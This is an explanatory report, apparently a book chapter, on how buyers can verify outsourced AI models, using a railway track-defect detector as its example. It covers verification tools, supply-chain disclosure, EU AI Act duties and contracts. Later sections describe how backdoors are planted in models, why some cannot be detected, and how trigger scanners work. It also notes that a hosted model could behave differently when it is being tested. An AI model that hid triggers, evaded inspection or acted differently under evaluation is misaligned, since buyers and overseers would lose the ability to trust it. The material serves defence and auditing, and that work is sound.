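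Verification tools have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between them. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 cases. Three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so in about a quarter of the cases the network did not have the property that researchers wanted to prove.

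A network could have all ten properties and still turn an aircraft toward danger in a situation that none of them covers. It would be better to show that the network agrees with the table everywhere. Ordinary training rarely achieves this, so Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, add a smaller table of corrections. They train a network on the original table, run it on every entry, and store the entries it gets wrong in the smaller one. In flight, the software checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if there is no matching entry.

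Christensen and colleagues applied this "Safety Net" to two simplified, open-source versions of the collision-avoidance system. The horizontal version uses 40 networks, each covering 53,792 grid points. The networks reproduced 99.65% of the table on average, leaving about 7,500 entries to correct. The vertical version uses nine networks, each covering about 4 million grid points. They reproduced 97.77%, leaving roughly 800,000 entries to correct. With the corrections added, both versions match the original table at every grid point. The horizontal version takes up about 5 megabytes and the vertical about 223, whereas a full table needs at least 4 gigabytes.

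The team trained and tested the network on the same data. This is normally a serious mistake, but it does no harm here because the data contain every case the network will ever be given, so memorising them is enough.

Agreement on every grid point is still weaker than agreement over a continuous region. The horizontal version has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, or about one every 9°. A network could give the right advice at 0° and 9° but the wrong advice at 5°, and checking the grid points would not reveal the error. Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding each real situation to the nearest grid point before the software chooses its advice. The network then never receives a bearing of 5°, but when the other aircraft is at 5°, the pilot gets the advice for 9°. Somebody has to show separately that this rounding is safe. The original table-based systems instead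 interpolated between neighbouring entries.

An earlier Safety Net study, which Christensen and colleagues describe, covered the space between the points. The researchers divided a restricted set of encounters, with both speeds fixed, into 304,000 boxes. They used DeepPoly and then exact solvers to check whether the network's possible advice matched the table's throughout each box, and stored the boxes where they could not confirm a match. This gives a stronger guarantee, and Christensen and colleagues leave extending their own method this way to future work.

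Neither approach checks whether the table's advice is good. The simplified versions also leave out much of the real problem. In the horizontal version, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A table for the full range of speeds and distances would have about 1.2 billion entries for each network, rather than 53,792.

The railway has no such table, because there are 256^1,000,000 possible grey images with one million pixels and 256 shades, and nobody knows the correct answer for more than a tiny fraction of them. Safety Nets suit a buyer who already has a trusted but large solution and wants a smaller one.

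### How large a network can a proof handle?

The 2026 competition's main track had 3,373 cases, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. That figure is a little flattering, because nearly a third of the cases came from one set of very small sentence classifiers. The results for individual tasks are more informative:

| Task | Weights in each network | Cases settled by α,β-CROWN |
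|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Tiny photographs, with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, with weights rounded to ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Tiny photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Larger photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

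The number of weights is not the only limit on verification. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network easily, probably in part because some of its cases allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are much harder to verify. Those in the competition had only two or three layers, yet α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of the 200 cases.

The regions are often tiny as well. In one set of tasks, a network must recognise an object indoors while the camera moves slightly, which is close to what the railway needs for a vibrating camera. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 cases, but the movements were roughly a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A camera on a moving train will shake far more.

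Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One, trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel, classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer stable for 66.0%. With changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. A railway that wants to miss no more than 1 defect in 1,000 cannot accept such a large loss of accuracy.

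The tools make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and NeuralSAT had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. On the small transformers, the tool ACT reported that the property held in all 200 cases, far more than any competitor. But the task's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported this every time would probably have gone unnoticed. A buyer should therefore run a second tool before relying on a proof. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

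Rounding causes another difficulty. Many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a real computer rounds after each step, so an input very close to the boundary between two answers can end up on the wrong side. The proof should therefore at least be about the inference model, and the buyer should ask for some margin between the proved bound and the limit.

In the few cases where a tool can prove most of what matters, proof greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose a proof covers all inputs except a share w of those that occur in real use, and the model fails on a fraction q of that share. The overall failure rate is then w × q, so showing that it is below p takes about 3w/p tests on the uncovered inputs, instead of 3/p tests on all inputs. If w is one in a million, showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes 3,000 tests instead of three billion. *How Often Does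 Your Program Fail?* makes this argument assuming that the distribution of real use is known exactly, which may be harder to achieve than the proof.

### Why language models rarely have anything to prove

Nobody can write "gives correct and harmless answers" as a condition on numbers. Whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning and on who is asking, and there are countless ways to phrase the same content. An inspector can examine the rail to settle whether the track-defect detector was right, but two careful readers can disagree about whether a chatbot's medical advice was acceptable.

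The sentence classifiers in the competition show how far researchers have to simplify. Some of the sentences are from users asking whether they are talking to a robot, included because EU law requires chatbots to disclose this. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers shorten to 30 numbers. They then draw a box around the sentence and its rephrasings, and check whether a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. It did in 418 of 1,080 cases.

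Both results are hard to interpret. A box contains many points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be something nobody could type. A new rephrasing may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof does not cover the model that turns sentences into numbers, which is far larger than the classifier.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and examines the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. It checks whether the predicted next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the input shift by at most 0.002. With one safety margin, the method confirmed this for 54% of 50 samples, but some of these confirmations were false. A wider margin removed the false confirmations and lowered the share to 40%. The evidence for the wider margin is that no errors turned up in the samples, so the result is partly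 a test rather than a proof. Stability also matters little to a buyer if the predicted word is wrong.

Buyers of language models must therefore rely mainly on behavioural evaluation, which involves giving the model many tasks and scoring its answers. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested language models that turn written descriptions into SysML v2, a notation for engineering designs. Of 604 first attempts, 309 passed an automatic conformance check. When the models could revise their work in response to the check, all 604 eventually passed. The zero-failure formula still applies here, so the failure rate after revision is below about 0.5% at 95% confidence for that mix of prompts and models.

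This result is largely due to the checker. A buyer who has one can reject every output that fails, without proving anything about the model. This works well when part of the requirement is formal, such as the grammar of a programming language. The check doesn't establish whether the design matches the description, so someone still has to read a sample of the outputs.

A single failure rate is also less useful for a language model than for the detector, because people use the same language model for very different tasks. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) groups tasks of similar difficulty into types, estimates a failure rate for each type, and weights these rates by how often each type occurs. Suppose the railway also buys a language model to summarise inspectors' reports. In tests, it gets 0.1% of routine reports and 5% of unusual ones wrong. If a tenth of the reports are unusual, the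 overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.6%. If three in ten are unusual, the same model has a failure rate of about 1.6%.

The buyer may not know the true mix, especially at first, so *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses a range for each type's share instead of a single figure. A common way to calculate the range is to add two imaginary reports to the log and let them be of any type. If the railway has logged ten reports and one was unusual, the share of unusual reports is between 1/12 and 3/12, and the overall failure rate is between 0.5% and 1.3%. With 1,000 reports in the same proportion, the failure rate's range shrinks to almost exactly 0.6%. Early on, the railway may therefore learn more from keeping a longer log of real use than from running more tests.

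## What can a buyer no longer check when development is outsourced?

A buyer can test a model's answers under all four supply arrangements, but most other checks need something the developer has. In the table below, "No" means the buyer usually gets nothing it could check itself, though it may get a written description.

| What the checker needs | Commissioned training | Purchased or downloaded weights | Adapted base model | Hosted service |
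|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | If the contract requires it | No | For the adaptation, but not for the base | No |
| Records of the training process | If the contract requires them | No | For the adaptation, but not for the base | No |
| Identity of any base model | If the developer declares it | No | Yes | No |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The exact version that will run | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
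| Control over later changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each "No" or "not" rules out a verification step. For the railway, the consequences could look like this:

| What is missing | Step that fails | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, downloaded weights | Tracing the data to its sources | All the training images came from a dry region, so the model has never seen wet rails |
| Training data, adapted base | Keeping test data separate from training data | The base's training set included the railway's test photographs, which a contractor had put online |
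| Training data, hosted service | Checking the labels | The labellers followed the rules of a railway that doesn't count missing bolts as defects |
| Training records, downloaded weights | Reproducing the result | The developer changed settings by hand after a crash, and nobody can repeat the run |
| Training records, adapted base | Reviewing the training settings | The base's developer shrank every image to save money, so the early layers never learned to pick out thin lines |
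| Training records, hosted service | Comparing results with targets set in advance | The model missed its target, and the provider lowered the target |
| Base model, downloaded weights | Describing the model completely | The railway buys a second detector as a backup, but both come from the same base and miss the same cracks |
| Base model, hosted service | Following up known faults | Researchers find a fault in a public base model, and the railway can't tell whether its service uses it |
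| Weights, hosted service | Proving the brightness requirement | The railway tests brightness changes of 5% and 10%, but the model loses alarms at 7% |
| Version that runs, hosted service | Verifying the inference model | The provider tests its full model but switches to a smaller one when the service is busy |
| Later changes, hosted service | Repeating the tests after a change | An update that helps other customers makes the detector worse in rain |

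### Data and suppliers that nobody has named

A buyer that lacks information about the training data can be misled even by its own tests. Suppose a share m of the railway's test defects were also in the training data, and the model has memorised them and never misses them. If it misses a share p of new defects, its expected miss rate in the test is (1 − m) × p. A detector that misses 2 in 1,000 new defects, twice the limit, will therefore appear to meet the limit if half of the test defects were in its training data. If the railway had a list of the training images, it could remove them from its test.

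Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe further risks with models that anyone can download. An attacker may have replaced the model with malware. The developer may have trained it with a vulnerable version of the training software, on poisoned data, or on data whose use is restricted. Attackers have already exploited some of these weaknesses. Measuring the miss rate would reveal few of these problems. A model trained on restricted data, for example, could work perfectly, and the problem might surface only when the data's owner objects.

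Sometimes the developer doesn't know the answers either. The railway's developer might buy images from a broker, send them to a labelling firm and start from another company's base model. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a financial adviser built from separate AI agents for data analysis, trading, execution and risk, each of which can have its own underlying model. Such a system may also call outside web services while it runs. The company that sells it may be unable to identify all its suppliers, and a supplier may not know where its product ends up.

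To get information through such a chain, the buyer can make an agreement with every supplier, or each company can collect information from its own suppliers and pass it on. Schnurr prefers the second method, since nobody can sign an agreement with a supplier they can't identify. It is more practical, but the buyer then depends on every company in between. If three companies in a row each pass on a warning 90% of the time, the buyer receives about 73% of the warnings.

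### Test results for a different detector

A developer who chooses the tests can mislead a buyer without reporting anything false. The track-defect detector gives each image a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The developer could report 0.8 misses per 1,000 defects at a low threshold and 0.7 false alarms per 10 km at a high one. Both figures would meet the railway's limits, even if the detector could not meet both at any single threshold. The railway should ask for both results at the same fixed threshold.

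The product can also behave differently when somebody is testing it. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) recall that software in Volkswagen's diesel engines recognised laboratory tests and altered the engine's performance. A provider that hosts its model could do much the same without tampering with it, by sending queries from a known tester's account to a better model.

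A mismatch can also arise without any intent to deceive, because developers often compress a model, by rounding its weights or removing those that seem to matter least, and then publish test results for the original. Suppose the original detector misses 6 defects in 10,000 and the compressed version misses the same 6 plus another 6. The two versions agree on 99.94% of defects, but the compressed one misses 12, which exceeds the railway's limit of 10.

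A buyer who has both the compressed and uncompressed versions of a model can compare them with little effort. The railway could run both on a million unlabelled images and send inspectors only where the outputs differ. This wouldn't find defects that both versions miss. A buyer who has only the compressed version should ignore the published results and test its own copy.

Customers of a hosted service have no copy of the model to test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check each other's models, and says that one of the main difficulties is making sure the evaluators have the correct model. A railway has much less power than a government to insist on proof of this.

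Even if the provider tests the right version, the results apply only until the next update. Testing all five kinds of defect takes at least 14,975 defects. If the provider updates the model every week and the railway uses fresh images each time, the railway needs at least 778,700 defects a year. It could detect some changes by resending a fixed set of images, but couldn't tell whether they improved the model. Refusing all updates would also block fixes for security holes and known errors.

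### Gaps that disclosure can't close

Many of these gaps exist only because a provider or developer withholds information. A provider could easily name its base model, publish a version number with every answer or announce its updates. Training data is harder to disclose. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that releasing it often conflicts with data-protection law or with contracts, and that access to a model's weights may leak personal data. A developer who gives these reasons for refusing may therefore be telling the truth.

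Even if the developer disclosed everything, including ten million training images, one person would need about eight working years to look through the images at five seconds each. The railway could look at a random sample of 30,000 instead. But if 100 of the ten million images have a dangerous labelling error, the sample has only a 26% chance of containing at least one of them, and the inspector would still have to recognise the error.

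Repeating the training may cost too much. Suppose the developer adapted a base model using eight processors for five days. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, repeating the adaptation would cost $1,920, which the railway could easily afford. If training the base model took 1,000 processors 30 days, repeating it would cost $1.44 million, and checking whether the training is stable takes several repeats. So the railway can check the adaptation this way but probably not the base model.

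A repeated training run may not match the original even if the developer was honest. Processors that work in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and small differences can grow during training. The railway would have to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a dishonest developer could hide tampering within that margin.

Full disclosure also can't make the weights readable or supply photographs of cracked rails that nobody has taken. The railway would face these problems even if it had trained the detector itself, so they are a poor argument against outsourcing. Outsourcing makes checking harder because the developer keeps some information secret and the railway has to repeat work that an in-house team would have watched.

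### Who has to verify a bought-in model?

The law usually puts the duty to verify on the company that sells or uses the finished system, rather than on whoever trained the model inside it. This makes sense because that company knows what the system is for, but it may have no right to the evidence that verification requires.

The EU's AI Act puts most of the duties for a high-risk system on its "provider", which is roughly the company that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name. The Act leaves rail equipment largely to separate legislation, so a hiring tool is a better example. Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to assess job applications, which is a high-risk use. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the employer has changed the chatbot's intended purpose and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Its duties include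 making sure the system is accurate, keeping logs and reporting serious incidents.

The chatbot's original provider loses those duties for this system but must help the employer meet them. An amendment in July 2026 spelled out what this help includes:

- technical documentation good enough to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failures
- technical access for testing.

However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system. The employer then has all the duties but no right to the documents. In practice, the employer should choose another chatbot, because it would struggle to show that this one complies.

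A company that supplies part of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and other help it will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. So an employer that builds its tool around a small open-source program for sorting CVs has no right to help from the program's developer.

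The written agreement is compulsory for open general-purpose models, even though the publisher may never have heard of the employer. Normally, a general-purpose model's provider must also give documentation to companies that build on the model. But under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, this duty does not apply to open-source models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The publisher must still release a summary of the training content.

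Companies that don't get the documentation they are entitled to can complain to the European Commission, which asks for enough information to assess the alleged breach and, where possible, supporting evidence (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). A refused request might be enough to show that documents are missing, but a company will find it harder to show that the documents it received are wrong.

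Access can also end after the system enters service. The provider of a high-risk system must keep the system's automatic logs, but only those under the provider's control. Schnurr notes that this typically excludes logs on a hosted model's servers. The provider must also investigate serious incidents, but the Act places no equivalent duty on suppliers, so the provider has to rely on whatever the written agreement includes.

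Schnurr wants to limit suppliers' duties further. They would apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and suppliers could generally opt out by ruling out high-risk uses. Schnurr's concern is that rules meant for high-risk systems could otherwise spread to ordinary digital services, and that suppliers might withdraw useful products. That could well happen. But the proposal would leave more buyers without access, and it comes from a project that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. (The views are Schnurr's own.)

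None of the high-risk duties apply yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending regulation, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The supplier duties start on the same dates, and the amendment also made breaches of the supplier duties punishable by fines.

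Most systems on the market or in service by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. An unannounced update to a hosted model could perhaps count as such a change, and an employer might then take on the duties without noticing.

### Medical devices and banks

Medical-device rules are stricter about outsourcing. Draft guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, IMDRF (2026), covers supplier controls from planning and selection to monitoring and re-evaluation. According to NSF, a testing and certification organisation, manufacturers remain responsible under the draft for work they outsource. They should also manage suppliers throughout a device's life, including after sale.

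On 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted most of ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, into its rules. It also began using a new inspection process that day, described on its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* page. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI supply chain management for devices*, advises manufacturers that they can't treat AI components as black boxes and need evidence that somebody has verified and controlled each process, including training and data labelling. This is the firm's interpretation rather than the text of the rule, but a manufacturer that follows it could hardly use downloaded weights of unknown origin.

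Updates that a supplier makes without telling the manufacturer are a particular problem, because the manufacturer can't check them in advance. The FDA explained in its 2025 draft guidance that manufacturers must have procedures to validate or verify design changes before making them. It was describing the old rules, but it considers the new ones substantially similar.

A manufacturer can describe planned updates to the FDA in advance and, once the agency has authorised the plan, make them without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A buyer could write a similar arrangement into a contract.

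US bank regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold a model's code, data or methodology. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. The agencies maintain that the same principles of risk management apply to vendor models. They describe it as sound practice to understand a vendor model's design and the data behind it, although the vendor may withhold this information.

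The guidance gives banks no rights against vendors, but it suggests some checks that need little access, such as comparing a model's predictions with what later happened or with another model's predictions. It also suggests restricting a model's use or monitoring it more closely when a bank has to use it before validation is complete. A bank could reasonably do the same when a vendor's secrecy keeps validation incomplete.

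The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that buys a language model gets only the general advice to choose suitable controls.

### What a contract can and can't fix

The law gives buyers limited access, so they have to negotiate for more. The railway can do this when it commissions a detector. A small customer of a large hosted service will probably have to accept the standard terms, and someone who downloads free weights usually has nobody to negotiate with. The AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to publish template contract terms for high-risk systems, but they would be voluntary.

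The developer should disclose more than a general description of its training data. The railway could ask for a list of sources, the number of images from each, the labelling instructions and a random sample that the railway selects. It could also ask for a hash of every training file, which would let it detect later changes to the data. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists such hashes among the protections the FDA recommends. But a hash can't show that the data were any good, or that the developer trained on these files and no others. The developer also can't disclose what it doesn't know about its base model.

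Audit rights let the buyer visit the developer, inspect its systems and question its staff. The developer's contracts with the labelling firm and other subcontractors should contain the same rights, because otherwise the buyer can't audit them. Interviews may be especially useful, since an engineer may mention a shortcut that nobody wrote down. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help verify many kinds of claims about AI development. But auditors can't recover deleted files, and they see only a small part of the work.

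The contract should also let the railway hold back its own test set, with the alarm threshold fixed in advance and a limited number of attempts. This is probably the most valuable term for the railway, because it tests the requirement directly and doesn't depend on the developer's records. It works less well with a hosted service, because the railway has to send its test images to the provider, which could keep them. The contract can require the provider to delete the images, but the railway would have trouble checking that it did. The test is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor, or a failure on a kind of crack that the test set doesn't contain.

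If the provider promises notice of changes, the contract needs to define "change". If the term covers only retraining, the provider can compress the model, move the alarm threshold or alter how the service prepares images without telling the railway. The railway should include all of these and ask for, say, 60 days' notice, with the old version available until it has tested the new one. It could accept a shorter period for urgent security fixes and agree on a list of minor changes that need no retest. But notice doesn't give the railway the defects it needs for another test, and it doesn't help if the provider breaks the promise or a subcontractor changes something without telling the provider.

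Access to training records should include the failed attempts. The railway would want the settings, starting points and error curves for every training run, and the date and result of every test, because these could show whether the delivered model passed by luck. The contract should also say how long the developer must keep the records, because the railway may need them years later, after an accident. But the developer writes these records itself. A dishonest one could leave out failures or invent records, and receiving compensation after a derailment would be much worse for the railway than knowing beforehand.

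## Can inspection find behaviour that a developer has hidden in a model?

A dishonest developer can invent its training records, but it still has to hand over the weights if the railway is to run the detector itself. The railway could therefore look for a backdoor in the finished model. Ordinary testing is a poor way to do this. Suppose the trigger, the feature that sets off the hidden behaviour, appears in one of every billion images. The chance that 30,000 randomly chosen test images all lack it is

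(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.99997

The railway would need about three billion images for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, according to the zero-failure formula. Even then, it would probably not notice the backdoor, because a crack that the model misses due to the backdoor looks like any other missed crack.

A deliberate search works only if the tester guesses the trigger, which could be blue chalk or a crushed drinks can instead of yellow paint. Guessing is even harder with language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Many have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. That makes about 33 trillion three-token phrases, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need over 1,000 years to try them all.

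### The limit on detection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient inspection can find. It concludes that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to accept some risk of a backdoor.

That seems right, but the proof shows that such models can exist, not that most supplied models are like this. It doesn't establish how many developers would want to plant a backdoor, or whether those who did would choose this kind. The result covers any model if the inspector can only query it, but if the inspector also has the weights and training data, the proofs cover only two fairly simple training methods, which a developer would be unlikely to use for the track-defect detector. A buyer shouldn't take much comfort from that limit,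 since *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern neural networks.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the limit on inspection for backdoors that reach the model only through false labels on training examples. Training on those labels teaches the model the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

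This result is of limited help to the railway. The defender needs examples that show which images set off the backdoor, and Kaneko expects these to come from deliberate attack exercises or from investigating incidents, which on a railway could include a derailment. The result also concerns reconstructing the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover someone who can alter the weights directly, as an outside developer can, so it fits a dishonest labelling firm better than a dishonest developer.

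### Detectors that learned from known backdoors

TrojAI, which began in 2020, was a large public attempt to build detectors. It was funded by IARPA, which pays for research for the US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. In each round, the organisers trained clean and backdoored models, gave some to the research teams as examples, and kept others back for blind tests.

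The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models, when the detector's builders have a set of similar models for reference. Trigger inversion searches backwards for a change to the input that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew larger.

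An image-classification round in February 2021, with 288 models, comes closest to the railway's problem. Two teams produced detectors good enough for the organisers' later analysis, and these averaged ROC-AUCs of 0.90 and 0.91. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Both results are good, but detectors this accurate would still leave the railway with some missed backdoors or false alarms.

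The blind tests used new models from the same round as the examples, so the backdoors were similar to those in the examples. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted to the features of a round. Many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Adapting a method that worked on images to handle text often took a lot of extra work.

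Detectors also had trouble with weaker backdoors. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored perfectly on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the score fell in the worst case to roughly that of guessing. That is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. But the railway can't ignore weak backdoors, since one that hid only half of the painted cracks could still cause a derailment.

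The railway could build its own reference set. The simpler TrojAI image models took five to ten hours each to train on one high-end processor, so training 300 would take 1,500 to 3,000 hours. At the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier, that is $3,000 to $6,000, which is cheap compared with collecting cracked rails. However, the railway would have to choose the triggers for its backdoored examples, and a detector trained on dabs of paint might not recognise other triggers. The railway would also need the developer's architecture and training settings to make the examples similar enough.

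Some alarms come from flaws that a model has learned without any tampering. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural Trojans" and give the example of a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Similarly, if the railway's repair crews marked mended rails with yellow paint, an honestly trained detector could learn that paint means "sound". An alarm about this detector would wrongly suggest sabotage, but it would still be useful to the railway because the detector would miss a new crack beside a paint mark.

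Much recent work concerns LoRA adapters, small files of changes that users add to a large base model to specialise it. People share these files widely, and their small size makes them easier to inspect. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tested a detector that reads only an adapter's weights, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. It classified 97% of them correctly and raised false alarms on fewer than 2% of the clean ones. Labelling every adapter clean would have been 80% accurate. All 500 adapters were for a single base model, Llama-3.2-3B, so the result may not carry over to others. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that its weight-based detector had to be calibrated to the base model, whereas a detector based on behaviour worked on other models without retuning.

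*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026), published by the security company CrowdStrike, presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. A buyer should ask CrowdStrike which base models and triggers it used to develop the method, and how well the method performed on others.

### Scanning without knowing the trigger

A buyer usually doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect, so a detector that needs no examples would be more useful. Microsoft has built one for language models with downloadable weights, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the hidden behaviour. The scanner works in four steps:

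1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues with text of its own, often including memorised training examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer departs from the usual one.
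4. It tries the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. Detection varied between model families, from 4 of 6 in one to 12 of 12 in another. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

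The scanner had no backdoored examples to learn from and no information about the trigger. But the team made 45 of the 47 backdoored test models itself, and all 47 had one of only two hidden behaviours. The scanner's last step measured similarity between answers to detect the fixed sentence and used a code-security tool to detect the insecure code, so a buyer worried about, say, biased financial advice would have to supply another measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss other types of backdoor, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

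Memorisation may not always be strong enough for this approach. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of it in a backdoored model they had trained. Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean one trained to reproduce the suspect's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model learns only the suspect's normal behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts that involve the hidden behaviour.

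One of the test models answered with a quotation from Voldemort when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On prompts that triggered this behaviour, the difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. On similar prompts that didn't trigger it, the difference was about four standard deviations above that average. These smaller differences are useful because a buyer who has never thought of Harry Potter may still see several prompts about wizards near the top of the list.

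The method worked on several backdoors that other people had planted, though less clearly on some. It had not been used on these backdoors before, but the pool of 518 groups of test prompts deliberately included a few on subjects close to the triggers. The method also requires a model that the buyer already knows to be clean. It only ranks the prompts, and even a clean model produces a top ten, so somebody has to decide whether the top-ranked prompts are evidence of a backdoor.

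*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger in a model's weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token it ranked highest in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. The method doesn't require known backdoors or a suspicion that the model has one. However, the 14 backdoors were in two small models, and the method did worse on eight models trained to evade it. Their weights still contained traces of the trigger, but other tokens ranked higher overall.

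### When the auditor knows what to fear

A buyer sometimes knows which behaviour would be dangerous without knowing what might trigger it. The railway, for example, mainly fears that its detector will stay silent. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this knowledge helps, using about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The auditor had the weights and knew the behaviour, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison.

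Three search methods that adjust an input step by step never recovered the planted trigger. They found "jailbreaks", which are phrases that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. A simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the hidden behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list and tried each token in the position where the trigger would activate the backdoor. An auditor could find a one-token trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary, but could not try every possible long phrase.

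False alarms were common in models that were easy to mislead. In one model that labelled messages "safe" or "unsafe", 97% of the random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first place on the list was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues point out that such weakness is itself a warning sign. A buyer could reasonably reject that model without knowing whether anyone had planted a backdoor.

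Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the auditor knows the hidden action. They tried to use the model's internal workings to recover triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

In a blind audit, one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another team looks for it without being told what it is. The auditors can't tune a tool to the answer, so their position is closer to a buyer's than in most detector tests. Haselhorst and colleagues describe such audits as feasible but labour-intensive. The railway could pay for one before fitting the detector to its trains, but probably not for every update.

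### Removing a backdoor without finding it

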